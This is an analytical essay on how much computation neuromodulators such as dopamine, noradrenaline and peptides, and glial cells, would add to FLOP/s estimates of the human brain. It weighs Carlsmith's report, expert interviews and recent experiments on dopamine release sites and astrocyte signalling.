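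Carlsmith cites a 2012 estimate by Zhu and colleagues that a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. By their estimate, neurons account for 96 percent of the energy used in the cortex's grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and most synapses, and 68 percent of that used in its white matter, which consists mainly of axons. Carlsmith takes this as a sign that neurons are more central to signaling. But in discussing learning, he says that a detailed model of a process can take many FLOP/s even when the process itself uses very little energy.

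Carlsmith's best guess is that electrical synapses add nothing substantial to his estimate, although neither their speed nor their precision is a reason to count them for less. These synapses are direct channels that pass current from one cell to another in a fraction of a millisecond. Chris Eliasmith told him that a model can treat one as a connection that updates at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that is 1,000 updates per second, while a chemical synapse receives about one spike per second. Electrical synapses would have to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical ones to need no more computation in total, and Carlsmith doesn't show that they are. He says his guess rests mainly on his sense that experts consider their role minor.

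His overall best guess, that none of these mechanisms adds much to the baseline, is also based mainly on his sense that computational neuroscientists treat spikes, and changes at the synapses that carry them, as the main way the brain processes information. He gives less weight to his own review of the mechanisms' speed, precision, prevalence and relevance, which he treats as a first look that seems compatible with the specialists' view. He concedes that their view could come from outdated assumptions or the limits of experiments.

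That is a weaker basis than the table suggests. He acknowledges that the experts he interviewed weren't a representative sample, and he thinks the way he found them probably favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. Some of the comments behind his impression of the field aren't public. He also names neuromodulation and glia as prominent possible reasons his range could be too low.

His probabilities suggest that he worries more about other things than slow signals. For one type of model, which has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, he gives about a 25 percent chance that the minimum compute needed is above 1e17 FLOP/s. His specific reasons include computation in dendrites, complicated learning, and the possibility that a model must update every synapse at every time step. He also mentions that modelling biology and chemistry in detail generally takes a lot of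 compute, but he doesn't name neuromodulators or glia.

### What the experts said

This deference rests on interviews such as Zador's. His point that global signals need few bits is the clearest statement of the argument that slow signals take little compute, and he expects slow processes in general to add little computation too. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he believes neuromodulation is the dominant form of global signaling in the brain and may be very important to how a model functions. He thinks glia matter a great deal for understanding disease but are unlikely to matter for computing.

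Zador compares the problem to building a car with an existing car as the template. The builder needs to copy the engine and wheels but not the number of threads on each bolt, though a mechanic repairing the original would need exactly the right bolt. His rough estimate for the cortex is 1e13 FLOP/s, based on 1e10 neurons, each with 1e3 connections and one spike per second. It includes no allowance for slow signals.

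Zador thinks a model needs slow variables, because holding something in memory requires a handful of mechanisms that outlast a spike. His favourite candidate is short-term change in synaptic strength. He also points out that a process at every synapse takes far more computation than one at each cell body, because there are many more synapses than cells. His reason for thinking that global signals take little computation doesn't apply to slow changes that each synapse makes separately. He instead expects that a small number of FLOPs per spike would capture those changes.

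He says his views rest on "gut feeling and scientific aesthetic", and he expects many neuroscientists to say that nobody knows how much computation a brain would need. Similarly, many of the experts Carlsmith spoke to told him that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, come partly from intuition, from the tradition a person trained in, or from wanting one's own research to be important.

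Marblestone, then at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Zador about glia. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, he considers it clear that they play a computational role. He cites an experiment from Misha Ahrens's laboratory in which zebrafish glia accumulated evidence that the fish's actions were failing and then drove a change in behaviour. But he sees no evidence that including glia would change compute estimates by orders of magnitude, which leaves room for a smaller increase, such as a threefold one.

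His estimate also allows for the effects of neuromodulators on how a synapse responds to spikes. His low figure is one FLOP per spike through a synapse, and his best guess is 10 to 100. One reason for going above one is that a synapse might adjust its response to each spike according to several things, including which combination of neuromodulators is present. He can imagine a synapse with dozens of possible states, though he would find thousands of FLOPs per spike very strange. An estimate of 100 FLOPs per spike therefore already includes some allowance for the effects of slow signals, unlike an estimate of one.

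Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave the most definite figure for glia. In remarks that Carlsmith quotes, he says that they would imply a factor of two in the computation required, but that estimates are probably already wrong by many orders of magnitude. He sets glia aside because the other errors are so large, and doesn't appeal to slow calcium or broadcast signals. He isn't defending a low total either. Elsewhere he suggests that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses, and an estimate on that basis would be much higher.

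Zador thinks glia are probably irrelevant to computing. Marblestone thinks they compute but don't change the order of magnitude, and Kording thinks they might double the estimate of the brain's compute, which nobody knows to within a factor of thousands. On any of these views, a forecaster who cares only about orders of magnitude can ignore glia. Someone who wanted a figure accurate to within a factor of two couldn't.

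### Which figures are in use in 2026

Some recent work adopts Carlsmith's figure and, with it, his treatment of slow signals. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, published in January 2026, uses a human brain as a unit for estimating how many digital minds might exist. It acknowledges that the exact timing of signals and a neuron's chemical environment can affect what the neuron computes, and then relies on Carlsmith's estimate that 1e15 FLOP/s is needed to reproduce brain-like competence in a brain-like way. This is a reasonable use of an existing estimate, but it isn't independent support for it.

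Zanichelli and colleagues make new estimates of the compute needed to emulate whole brains, assuming 16-bit numbers and a time-based emulation, which advances all its variables in steps. By their estimates, one modern graphics processor could run a worm or fly brain, a mouse brain would need a relatively small cluster of processors, and a human brain a very large one. The estimates cover the theoretical load of the core model equations, so they include a slow signal only if the equations have a term for it. Zanichelli and colleagues also note that researchers have published far less about the compute needs of synapse models than of neuron models, although synapses often take up most of the computation. Much of the effect of neuromodulators occurs at synapses, the part of these estimates with the least research behind it.

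Their report also shows why the 2008 distinction between storage and computation matters more now. A slow variable takes up memory all the time, however rarely a program updates it. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer of 2004, with today's El Capitan in the United States. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power but only about 540 times the memory. By those figures, memory fell from about a quarter of a byte for each FLOP/s to about 0.003 bytes. If glia raised storage tenfold and computation by 1 percent, they would barely change a FLOP/s estimate but would make the machine much harder to build. Carlsmith's figures don't include this difficulty because he assumes the machine has enough memory.

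*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (May 2026), which measures the computing capacity of civilisations in units of one brain, takes a different view of slow signals. According to the paper, published estimates of brain compute range from 1e15 to 1e17 because adding dendrites and then slow signals to a count of spikes raises the estimate by orders of magnitude.

The explanation gives little reason to think that slow signals themselves take much computation. It groups them with dendrites and gives no separate number for either, so dendrites could account for the whole increase. To raise a total from 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s on their own, slow signals would have to take almost 1e17 FLOP/s. That is about a million FLOP/s per neuron, as much as running the Hodgkin-Huxley model, or 100 to 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse. Slow signals may need that much, but the paper contains no calculation that arrives at that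 figure.

Carlsmith's range also has an upper end of 1e17, which he reaches by allowing for more elaborate models of fast signaling and learning, without including any slow signals. So the spread in published estimates is not evidence that neuromodulators and glia need a lot of computation.

### Five grounds for a low figure

The reasons that these authors give for budgeting little or nothing fall into five groups, and they don't apply equally to neuromodulators and glia.

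| Ground | Neuromodulators | Glia |
|---|---|---|
| **Timescale:** slow changes need few updates | Diffusion and metabotropic receptors are slow | Calcium mostly changes over seconds, but some responses take about 0.1 seconds |
| **Addressing:** a message to many cells needs few variables | Many modulators act on groups of cells | Weak, because astrocytes can respond to a single synapse |
| **Counts:** few cells or events need few operations | Neurons release peptides rarely | There is about one glial cell per neuron |
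| **Energy:** cells that use little energy probably compute little | None of these authors uses it | A glial cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron |
| **Deference:** specialists treat the signal as secondary | Carlsmith's main reason | Carlsmith's main reason |

The argument that neuromodulators take little compute rests mainly on timescale and addressing. Rarity supports it for peptides, but dopamine neurons fire several times a second, and chemical signals as a class are very common. If a modulator changed each synapse differently, addressing would not reduce the compute needed, and the argument would depend entirely on how slowly those changes happened. For glia, the arguments from timescale and addressing have weakened as experiments have found faster and more local responses. The arguments from cell counts and energy remain, but both concern whole cells, so they give little indication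 of how many separate variables a model would need inside an astrocyte that touches two million synapses.

Deference is hard to weigh because it isn't independent of the other four. Zador discounts neuromodulators because of the addressing argument, so treating his opinion as further support for that argument would count it twice. The written estimates also draw on one another. AI Impacts took its point about timescale from Sandberg and Bostrom, and Carlsmith credits AI Impacts with the energy argument about glia. Amodei suggested to Carlsmith both the point about slow metabotropic receptors and the calculation that glia would less than double the budget.

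## Are neuromodulators really slow, broadcast and rare?

The argument that neuromodulators need little compute depends on claims that they act slowly, that they reach many cells at once and, in the case of peptides, that neurons release them rarely. Newer experiments, mostly on dopamine in the mouse striatum, have put much of this in doubt. But some findings that seem to call for more compute change neither the number of variables nor the update rate.

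### Fast release, slow receptors

Dopamine is traditionally called slow because all five of its receptor types in vertebrates are metabotropic, the slow kind. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), Marder gives an example in which a neuron's behavior changes about 200 milliseconds after a modulator binds to its receptor.

Early experiments by Arvid Carlsson also suggested that dopamine's timing didn't matter much. He gave rabbits reserpine, which stops neurons from loading dopamine into vesicles, the small packets from which they release it. The rabbits could no longer move. An injection of L-DOPA restored their movement while reserpine was still blocking the vesicles, so the neurons can't have been releasing dopamine in well-timed packets. This is better evidence than the success of L-DOPA in Parkinson's disease, where surviving neurons can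 still package the dopamine.

Recordings from moving animals show much quicker changes. Howe and Dombeck (2016), in *Rapid signaling in distinct dopaminergic axons during locomotion and reward*, imaged dopamine axons in the striatum of mice on a treadmill. The axons contained a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters, as it does when an axon fires, so the brightness indirectly measures dopamine release. Signals lasting less than a second accompanied the animals' movements, and triggering such signals artificially could start the mice running. Mostly different axons responded to unexpected rewards.

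Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, recorded fast dopamine signals in healthy people too, though in the lining of the nose rather than the brain. The volunteers learned to expect a drink in one task and money in another. Over repeated trials, the dopamine peak moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it. In the money task, the pattern changed quickly when the experimenters altered the size or timing of the reward without warning. A prediction error signal should behave this way, but the work is a preprint, and the link between dopamine in the nose and dopamine in the striatum still needs to be tested.

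Many newer recordings use sensors made from modified receptors that light up when a transmitter binds, but these sensors can also respond to the wrong transmitter. *Norepinephrine and dopamine sensor crosstalk depends on local innervation density* reports strong responses from a noradrenaline sensor in slices of striatum, which has almost no noradrenaline axons. A common dopamine sensor also responds to noradrenaline, at about 15 times the concentration it needs for dopamine. A dopamine recording from the cortex could therefore partly reflect noradrenaline. This problem doesn't affect Howe and Dombeck's recordings, because they measured calcium inside dopamine axons.

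A slow receptor reduces the compute a model needs only if it blurs successive releases together. A delay alone doesn't reduce it, because the model must still calculate every change and then apply it 200 milliseconds late. In midbrain neurons, the current that dopamine triggers through D2 receptors, one of the two main kinds of dopamine receptor, starts about 50 milliseconds after a stimulus, so updates every 10 milliseconds should follow it well. The estimates for regional modulator levels already assumed that rate, so fast dopamine leaves them at 1e11 FLOP/s or less. The estimate for a separate gain in each neuron assumed ten updates per second. Raising that to 100 increases the estimate from 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, or 10% of Carlsmith's preferred value for the whole brain. If only the roughly 1e8 neurons of the striatum need the higher rate, the increase is about 1e11 FLOP/s and the total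 stays close to 1e13.

Marder's objection to the argument from speed is about accuracy. Modellers often fix a modulator's level, work out how it changes the circuit, and then compute only the fast activity. She said this works only while the circuit is stationary, which it never really is on slow timescales. Updating the modulator continually deals with that problem and takes few FLOPs.

Addressing her other concern could take far more compute. The crustacean circuit she studies has about 30 neurons and about 30 modulators, and it passes smoothly from one mode to another. She said that if a model neuron has three kinds of ion channel where the real one has eight, its behaviour will jump abruptly as conditions change. A more detailed model neuron would fix this. Simulating the whole brain with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which has three currents, would take about 1e17 FLOP/s, and eight currents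 might take two or three times as much. Neuromodulation would be the reason for the extra compute, but a budget like Carlsmith's would count that compute under firing decisions.

Carlsmith thinks even the three-current model is more than tasks require. He points out that very different settings of the same circuit can produce similar rhythms, so a model needn't match any one of them precisely. That is a good reply to a demand for exact parameters, but it doesn't address Marder's point about transitions, which most models still fail to capture. She believes smooth transitions matter especially in big brains, but her evidence comes from a circuit of 30 neurons and she doesn't quantify the claim.

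### Different messages for different regions

A strictly broadcast signal would have the same value everywhere, but dopamine signals differ between neighbouring axons. *Unique functional responses differentially map onto genetic subtypes of dopamine neurons* compared axons from three genetic subtypes of dopamine neuron in mice on a treadmill. Signals in two of the subtypes occurred mostly when the mice slowed down, and signals in the third mostly when they sped up. At nearly every recording site in the striatum, the first two subtypes also responded to unexpected water and to puffs of air in the face. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues likewise found distinct signals in the dopamine neurons that supply different parts of the striatum (*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*).

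These regions may still be doing the same kind of calculation. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports stimulating output neurons in three parts of the striatum and recording dopamine release in each. In all three, dopamine responded in two opposing phases, as expected if it signals the change in predicted reward from one moment to the next. The calculation's settings seemed to vary by region, but the difference in how steeply each region discounted later rewards wasn't statistically significant.

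This variation adds variables but little compute. Ten neuron subtypes with separate signals in each of 100 regions would make 1,000 signals, far fewer than the 1e8 levels in a model that tracks 100 modulators in every cubic millimetre.

The firing of dopamine neurons may also not be enough to determine the local dopamine level. Some neurons within the striatum release acetylcholine, which can trigger dopamine release directly from the axon. *Regional heterogeneity of striatal cholinergic interneurons*, a review, describes dopamine levels that climb as an animal approaches a reward even though the midbrain dopamine neurons don't fire more. It also notes that evidence for this interaction in living animals has historically been sparse and inconsistent. If the effect is real, a model needs another input for each local level, which adds about two FLOPs per update without changing the number of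 levels or the update rate. The baseline already covers the firing of the acetylcholine neurons.

### How far one release travels

Neuroscientists call dopamine a volume transmitter because it diffuses through the fluid between cells and acts on receptors away from where the axon released it. Most dopamine receptors lie outside synapses. Dopamine axons have many vesicle-filled swellings, most of which don't face a specialised receiving site.

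The release side is more organised. An ordinary synapse has an active zone, a patch of scaffolding proteins that holds vesicles next to calcium channels, ready for release. Super-resolution microscopy of the mouse striatum showed clusters of the same proteins in about 30% of the swellings on dopamine axons. Deleting the gene for one of these proteins, RIM, in mice stopped spikes from triggering dopamine release, but deleting the gene for another, ELKS, had no effect. Sites with this machinery release dopamine quickly and with high probability. On average, there is one working site per 4 micrometres of axon, or one per 25 cubic micrometres of striatum.

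A single release of dopamine probably doesn't reach far. The dopamine from one vesicle thins out to less than 200 nanomolar within about 3 milliseconds, while in most brain-slice experiments the concentration that half-activates the receptors is in the micromolar range, several times higher. That suggests an effective reach of less than a micrometre. Sandberg and Bostrom cite 20 micrometres, but that is the distance at which dopamine is detectable, and detection takes much less dopamine than activating the receptors. When many axons fire together, though, dopamine from neighbouring sites overlaps faster than the axons can take it back up, and it reaches receptors well away from any release site.

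Marder raised the same issue when Carlsmith suggested that a broadcast modulator might need only one variable. She said that a chemical travels further when a neuron releases more of it, so its spatial scale isn't constant. For a chemical that spreads freely from a point, the peak concentration falls with the cube of the distance, so releasing eight times as much doubles the reach. Noradrenaline seems to behave this way. In the sensor study, a train of 20 stimuli to slices of mouse cortex produced a peak about five times as high as a single stimulus.

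Her point rules out a single number for the whole brain, but a grid could still work. If a model stores one neuromodulator level for each cube of tissue and lets neighbouring cubes mix, a larger release spreads further without extra variables. The cubes have to be small enough to capture the shortest reach that matters, which might be less than a micrometre for a single dopamine release.

Recent experiments suggest that such short distances matter. Yee, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete spatiotemporal encoding of striatal dopamine transmission*, recorded from striatal neurons with D2 receptors while activating only a few release sites. The responses stayed in separate patches along the dendrites. The receptors acted both directly on nearby membrane and through chemical messengers inside the cell, and these two effects differed in area and timing. A model that kept both would need two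 variables per patch. *Synapse-like Specializations at Dopamine Release Sites Orchestrate Efficient and Precise Neuromodulatory Signaling*, a preprint, reports that release was concentrated at swellings that touch a neuron with dopamine receptors, and that most other swellings were largely silent.

A University of Colorado Anschutz press release, *New discovery reveals dopamine operates with surgical precision*, contrasts a chemical "broadcast system" with a "postal service". Later work from the same group supports both descriptions. In the preprint *Distinct forms of dopamine transmission control locomotion and learning*, McGregor, Yee and colleagues (2026) removed the release that makes dopamine build up in the fluid between cells. Local, point-to-point signals still activated the receptors. The mice moved less, but point-to-point release was enough to support motor learning and learned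 associations. This fits with Carlsson's rabbits, which moved again without any packaged release, and with evidence that L-DOPA only partially relieves learning deficits.

On this evidence, the dopamine signal that supports movement needs few variables and the one that supports learning may need very many. A human striatum has a volume of roughly 10 cubic centimetres. If it had release sites as dense as a mouse's, there would be about 4e11 of them, or four for every neuron in the brain. A model could handle them in several ways:

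| Model of dopamine in the striatum | Variables | Updates per second | FLOPs per update | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level in each cubic millimetre | 1e4 | 100 | 10 | 1e7 |
| 50 patches of dendrite on each of 1e8 neurons | 5e9 | 100 | 10 | 5e12 |
| Every release site, updated when a spike arrives | 4e11 | 5 | 10 | 2e13 |
| Every release site, updated every 10 milliseconds | 4e11 | 100 | 10 | 4e14 |

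The largest figure is 40% of Carlsmith's preferred value for the whole brain, although it covers a structure that makes up about 1% of the brain's volume. That is probably far more than a model needs. A neuron's response depends on the dopamine at its own receptors, so the figure in the second row may be enough if the model can treat the sites near each patch as a group. Yee and colleagues' two routes would double that figure to 1e13.

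Judging by the third row, dopamine neurons also contribute more activity than their spike count implies. They produce at most one in 2,000 of the brain's spikes, but each spike would arrive at about 400,000 release sites. That makes 2e12 arrivals per second, or 0.2 to 20 percent of Carlsmith's figure for spikes through synapses.

### Rare packets

The rarity argument is strongest for peptides. Leng and Ludwig, as quoted by Carlsmith, estimate that a single nerve terminal releases one peptide vesicle about every 400 spikes. But a neuron with 1,000 such terminals would release two or three vesicles per spike, so a whole cell could release peptides quite often.

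Even so, the releases take little compute. If every synapse in the brain were also a peptide terminal, which is certainly too many, Carlsmith's estimate of 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second would imply 2.5e10 to 2.5e12 vesicle releases per second. At 100 FLOPs each, that is 2.5e12 to 2.5e14 FLOP/s, or a quarter of a FLOP per spike through a synapse, compared with one FLOP in the lowest baseline.

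Dopamine neurons fire too often to count as rare, but each of their release sites may release dopamine only rarely. After a single stimulus, release stays depressed for tens of seconds, 10 to 100 times longer than at ordinary synapses. The first spike uses up around 60% of the vesicles that are ready for release. A site in an axon that fires five times a second will therefore release nothing for most of those spikes. A program could skip most of the updates in the third row of the table, but it would have to store the time when each site will next be ready.

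A peptide's effects are less sparse than its releases. A cube of brain tissue 0.1 millimetres on a side holds about 100 neurons. If each released one vesicle every three seconds and the peptide lasted a minute, the contents of about 2,000 vesicles would be present at any time. Peptides also spread hundreds of micrometres, so more would arrive from neighbouring cubes. The total would hardly change from one second to the next, so a model could track it without following individual releases.

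### Dozens of peptide networks

Even if each slow chemical takes little compute, a long list of them could add up to a lot. Smith and colleagues' 2019 study, which Carlsmith cites for its dozens of peptide networks, analysed gene activity in 22,439 neurons from the mouse cortex. Almost every neuron was making at least one peptide and at least one peptide receptor. The 18 peptide genes and 29 receptor genes in the study formed 37 matching pairs. Gene activity shows which cells could send and receive a peptide, but not how often they do or what effect it has.

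A generous model of such a system might include 100 chemicals, each with its own level in every 0.1-millimetre cube of the brain. There are about 1e9 of these cubes, so the model would track 1e11 levels. Peptides last for minutes, so one update per second is ample. At 10 FLOPs per update, the model would need 1e12 FLOP/s.

Simulating the neurons' responses takes more compute. For each neuron, every level has to be multiplied by the neuron's sensitivity to that chemical and the results added up, which takes 200 FLOPs per update. With 1e11 neurons and one update per second, that is 2e13 FLOP/s, which is 2% of Carlsmith's preferred value and twice the low end of his baseline for spikes through synapses. Ten updates per second would take 2e14 FLOP/s. Real neurons have receptors for only some of the chemicals, so 200 FLOPs is probably too many.

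If sensitivity depends on cell type, the model needs less memory, because neurons of the same type can share one list of sensitivities. Even 5,000 types would need only 500,000 numbers. Computation is harder to share, because a 0.1-millimetre cube with 100 neurons of many types may have only one or two of each, and then every neuron needs its own calculation. If a resolution of one cubic millimetre were fine enough, each cube would hold about 1e5 neurons. With 100 types per cube, the responses would take 2e10 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what separate calculations for every neuron would take.

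*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez et al., 2023) combined maps of gene activity with tests of which peptides activate which receptors in this worm, which has 302 neurons. It found a wireless peptide network much denser than the worm's wiring diagram. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and measured calcium in the others. The responses differed from what the wiring predicted, and comparison with mutant worms that release peptides poorly showed that some of the difference came from signals that don't use synapses.

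The computation needed to simulate a network like this depends less on its density than on the number of chemicals it uses. A table of the links between every pair of human neurons would have 1e22 entries. But the links that use one peptide depend only on how much each neuron releases, how sensitive each receiver is and how far apart they are. For 100 peptides, 2e13 numbers describe every neuron's output and sensitivity, and far fewer are needed if neurons of the same type share values. The model above already includes this kind of network, so the worm maps don't add any variables to it.

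Faster signals could add compute. Randi and colleagues found peptide-dependent signals in worms that took effect in less than a second, often between neurons with no direct wired connection. If all 100 chemicals needed 100 updates per second at every neuron, computing the responses would take 2e15 FLOP/s, twice Carlsmith's preferred value. That estimate would apply only if most peptides in a human brain acted this quickly, and signals in a worm travel much shorter distances.

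The model also assumes that the chemicals' effects add together. If each of the 4,950 pairs among the 100 chemicals had its own joint effect, computing the responses would take about 1e15 FLOP/s even at one update per second. Marder asks why the crustacean circuit needs about thirty modulators instead of three, and one possible answer is that their combinations matter. But receptors for different chemicals often act on the same few pathways inside a cell. Where they do, a model could add up the inputs to each pathway and compute the combined effect once.

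### Which chemicals fit the argument

The premises hold best for peptides and worst for dopamine released at single sites.

| Chemical | Slow? | Broadcast? | Rare? | Rough compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine, regional level | Partly: it can change in under a second | Yes, within a region | No | 1e7 FLOP/s for the striatum |
| Dopamine, single release sites | No: the D2 response starts in about 50 milliseconds | No: reach is probably under a micrometre | Per neuron no, per site yes | 5e12 to 4e14 FLOP/s for the striatum |
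| Noradrenaline | Partly: it builds up over a series of spikes | Probably, with a reach that varies | No | About 1e12 FLOP/s on a 0.1-millimetre grid |
| Peptides | Mostly, with some exceptions in worms | Yes, over hundreds of micrometres | Yes, at each terminal | 2e13 to 2e14 FLOP/s for 100 chemicals |

The entry for noradrenaline is the least certain, because its effects also pass through astrocytes and because the best evidence on release sites comes from dopamine in the striatum, where its axons are unusually dense. If a modulator had release sites that dense throughout the brain, it would have 4e13 of them. Updating each one five times a second would take 2e15 FLOP/s, twice Carlsmith's preferred value for the whole brain. Dopamine has far fewer release sites than that, since its axons are much sparser in most of the cortex.

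## Are glial signals really slow, coarse and minor?

The compute needed to model noradrenaline is hard to estimate, partly because some of its effects on neurons pass through astrocytes. Earlier estimates of brain compute assigned little or none to glia because glia don't outnumber neurons, use little energy, and seemed to signal slowly. Experiments have since found astrocyte signals that are more local than those estimates assumed, and some that control behaviour. The compute needed to model astrocytes depends mostly on how many separate signals each one carries at once, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

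### From whole cells to single synapses

In the classic astrocyte experiment, a researcher applies a chemical that activates the cell's metabotropic receptors, and calcium rises throughout the cell for up to tens of seconds. Responses like this gave astrocytes their reputation for being slow.

Two experiments that Carlsmith cites found quicker or more local responses. Panatier and colleagues (2011) found that in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, a single electrical pulse to the incoming nerve fibres was enough to raise calcium in a small stretch of a nearby astrocyte branch. Stobart and colleagues (2018) found that calcium in the cortex rose about 120 milliseconds after neurons became active, both in astrocytes' branches and in their endfeet, the parts that wrap around blood vessels. These quick responses mostly didn't depend on IP3R2, a protein that releases calcium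 from stores inside the astrocyte, so they probably have a different mechanism from the slow rise across the whole cell.

The review *Extracellular Calcium Influx Pathways in Astrocyte Calcium Microdomain Physiology* describes small calcium events in astrocytes' fine branches that vary in size and duration. They also occur when nearby synapses are silent, so not every local event is a response to a synapse. A model that only has to reproduce the astrocyte's effect on neurons might be able to leave some of these events out.

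Other signals are coarser than a single cell. Hirase, Qian and colleagues (2004), in *Calcium Dynamics of Cortical Astrocytic Networks In Vivo*, imaged the cortex of anaesthetised rats and found that calcium events in neighbouring astrocytes were loosely coordinated, more so when neurons fired more. Where neighbours act together like this, one number could represent several cells. According to *Network-level encoding of local neurotransmitters in cortical astrocytes*, the rules linking an astrocyte's inputs to its outputs are still poorly defined, partly because researchers don't know which scales of space and time to examine.

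Neither Panatier's nor Stobart's result shows what share of an astrocyte's signaling is fast, and a compute estimate depends heavily on that share. If a model updated fast variables 100 times a second and slow ones once a second, the average per variable would be about 2 updates per second with 1% of the variables fast, about 11 with 10% fast, and 100 with all of them fast.

### A fish that stops swimming

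The clearest evidence that glia control behaviour comes from larval zebrafish, which swim along with moving scenery to hold their position. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) used this reflex in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (norepinephrine is another name for noradrenaline). They held each fish in gel with its tail free and projected a moving pattern beneath it. In one condition, a flick of the tail shifted the pattern as though the fish had swum forward. In the other, tail flicks had no effect on the pattern, and the fish swam harder at first, then gave up and stayed still for tens of seconds.

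Mu and colleagues had traced much of the circuit in 2019, in the experiment that Marblestone cites as evidence that glia compute. When swimming fails, a group of noradrenaline neurons in the hindbrain fires. The noradrenaline raises calcium in radial astroglia, which resemble mammalian astrocytes. The astroglia then activate neurons that suppress swimming. A modeller could represent the evidence of failure building up in the glia as a running total that slowly decays.

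Chen and colleagues wanted to know how the astroglia pass the signal on to neurons. They first blocked the astroglia's response to noradrenaline with a drug. The fish still swam harder after failing, but they spent much less time motionless. Because a drug can reach every kind of cell, the researchers also bred fish in which only the astroglia made a protein that pumps calcium out. These fish stayed still for shorter periods.

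The messenger was ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. Astroglia released it when their calcium rose, and its level outside the cells jumped quickly, then fell over tens of seconds. Enzymes outside the cells convert ATP into adenosine, which activates the neurons that suppress swimming. Caffeine blocks adenosine receptors, and fish treated with it gave up less. Caffeine also acts in other ways, but a more specific blocker of one type of adenosine receptor had a similar effect.

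This signal determines whether the animal moves at all, yet it carries very little information, perhaps one switch in state every few tens of seconds. A model might need four numbers for it, the levels of noradrenaline, astroglial calcium, ATP and adenosine. Updating each number ten times per second, at 10 FLOPs per update, would take 400 FLOP/s. A larval zebrafish has roughly 100,000 neurons, and simulating them with the simplest firing rule, at 100 FLOP/s per neuron, would take 1e7 FLOP/s. The glial signal would add less than 0.01% to that. Even with separate numbers for 1,000 patches of brain, it would add only 4%.

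Four numbers may be too few to model these signals. Chen and colleagues report that noradrenaline activates astroglia across wide areas at nearly the same time, which supports a coarse model. But they point out that later stages of the signalling could vary by region, for example if some regions have more adenosine receptors than others. If these differences are fixed, modelling them would take a few more stored numbers and multiplications, but not more frequent updates.

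The fish with the calcium pump provide some evidence that the large, slow calcium signal accounts for most of the astroglia's effect, at least in this behaviour. Their astroglia still produced small local calcium events, but the large rises during failed swimming were much weaker, and the fish resumed swimming sooner. The glia aren't responsible for the whole response to noradrenaline, because the initial burst of harder swimming depended on a different type of receptor and didn't need the rise in astroglial calcium.

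### Noradrenaline at mouse synapses

A companion study, *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found much the same pathway in mammals, using recordings from slices of adult mouse hippocampus. Noradrenaline weakened excitatory synapses by making the sending neuron less likely to release its transmitter. Neuroscientists had generally assumed that it does this by acting on receptors on the neurons themselves.

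Lefton and colleagues tested the assumption by deleting one noradrenaline receptor, called α1A, from one type of cell at a time. Noradrenaline still weakened the synapses when neurons lacked the receptor, but had no effect on them when astrocytes lacked it. As in the fish, the astrocyte's signal led from ATP to adenosine, which here acted on receptors on the sending neurons. When the researchers used light to make noradrenaline axons fire once a second, the synapses weakened within 20 seconds, then recovered within two minutes after the light went off.

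The design is strong because it removes the natural trigger from one cell type and leaves everything else in place. However, the experiment tested only one receptor, in slices from one region, and the light-driven effect was modest. The deletion also missed about one neuron in nine, but that is unlikely to explain the result. If the effect depended on the receptor in neurons, removing it from the rest should have weakened the effect noticeably.

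Routing noradrenaline's effects through astrocytes adds little to an estimate of the brain's compute. A model that already included noradrenaline had to scale the strength of synapses anyway, and that scaling takes the same compute when the signal comes from an astrocyte. The added compute is for the steps between noradrenaline and the synapse. If each of 2e10 astrocytes is modeled with four numbers, each updated once per second at 10 FLOPs per update, those steps take 8e11 FLOP/s, less than 0.1% of Carlsmith's preferred estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

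The link also appears in the cortex. *Norepinephrine links astrocytic activity to regulation of cortical state* reports that astrocyte calcium rises just as neurons' activity shifts with arousal, and that this doesn't depend on the activity of nearby neurons. The timing alone can't prove that the astrocytes cause the shift. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*, a 2025 review, describes a second route in the hippocampus, where noradrenaline makes astrocytes release lactate, which supports neurons while memories form. A task estimate might treat lactate like blood flow, as a supply that must be present but needn't be modelled in detail.

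Earlier work on astrocytes and synapses was much less consistent. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes*, a 2014 review, describes two genetic manipulations of astrocyte calcium in mouse hippocampal slices, neither of which noticeably changed excitatory transmission. One raised calcium through a foreign receptor, and the other reduced it by removing IP3R2. The review suggests that the way experimenters stimulate astrocytes might explain the conflicting results. *Functional Roles of Astrocyte Calcium Elevations*, a 2018 review, lists more null results alongside a series of positive ones.

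Experiments that changed calcium more directly did find effects. *Astroglial calcium signaling displays short-term plasticity and adjusts synaptic efficacy* reports that filling astrocytes with a substance that binds calcium cut the cells' responses by about 70% and strengthened nearby synapses. That agrees with what Lefton and colleagues saw when they applied a drug that blocks the α1A receptor without adding noradrenaline. *Neuronal activity determines distinct gliotransmitter release from a single astrocyte* instead raised calcium, using light to release it inside one astrocyte. This first strengthened synaptic transmission and then weakened it for longer. An astrocyte's effect can therefore change sign over time, so a model of it would need more than a single decaying variable. That might multiply the FLOPs per cell by two or three, which matters little while each cell has only a handful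 of variables.

### What the energy buys

The energy argument for discounting glia starts from Zhu and colleagues' estimate that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. If energy tracked computation exactly, and there were one glial cell per neuron, glia would need about 3% as much compute as neurons, or 3e13 FLOP/s against 1e15 for neurons. The intuition comes from ordinary computers, where, as Carlsmith remarks, it would be somewhat surprising if the part that did 99% of the information-processing used less than half the energy.

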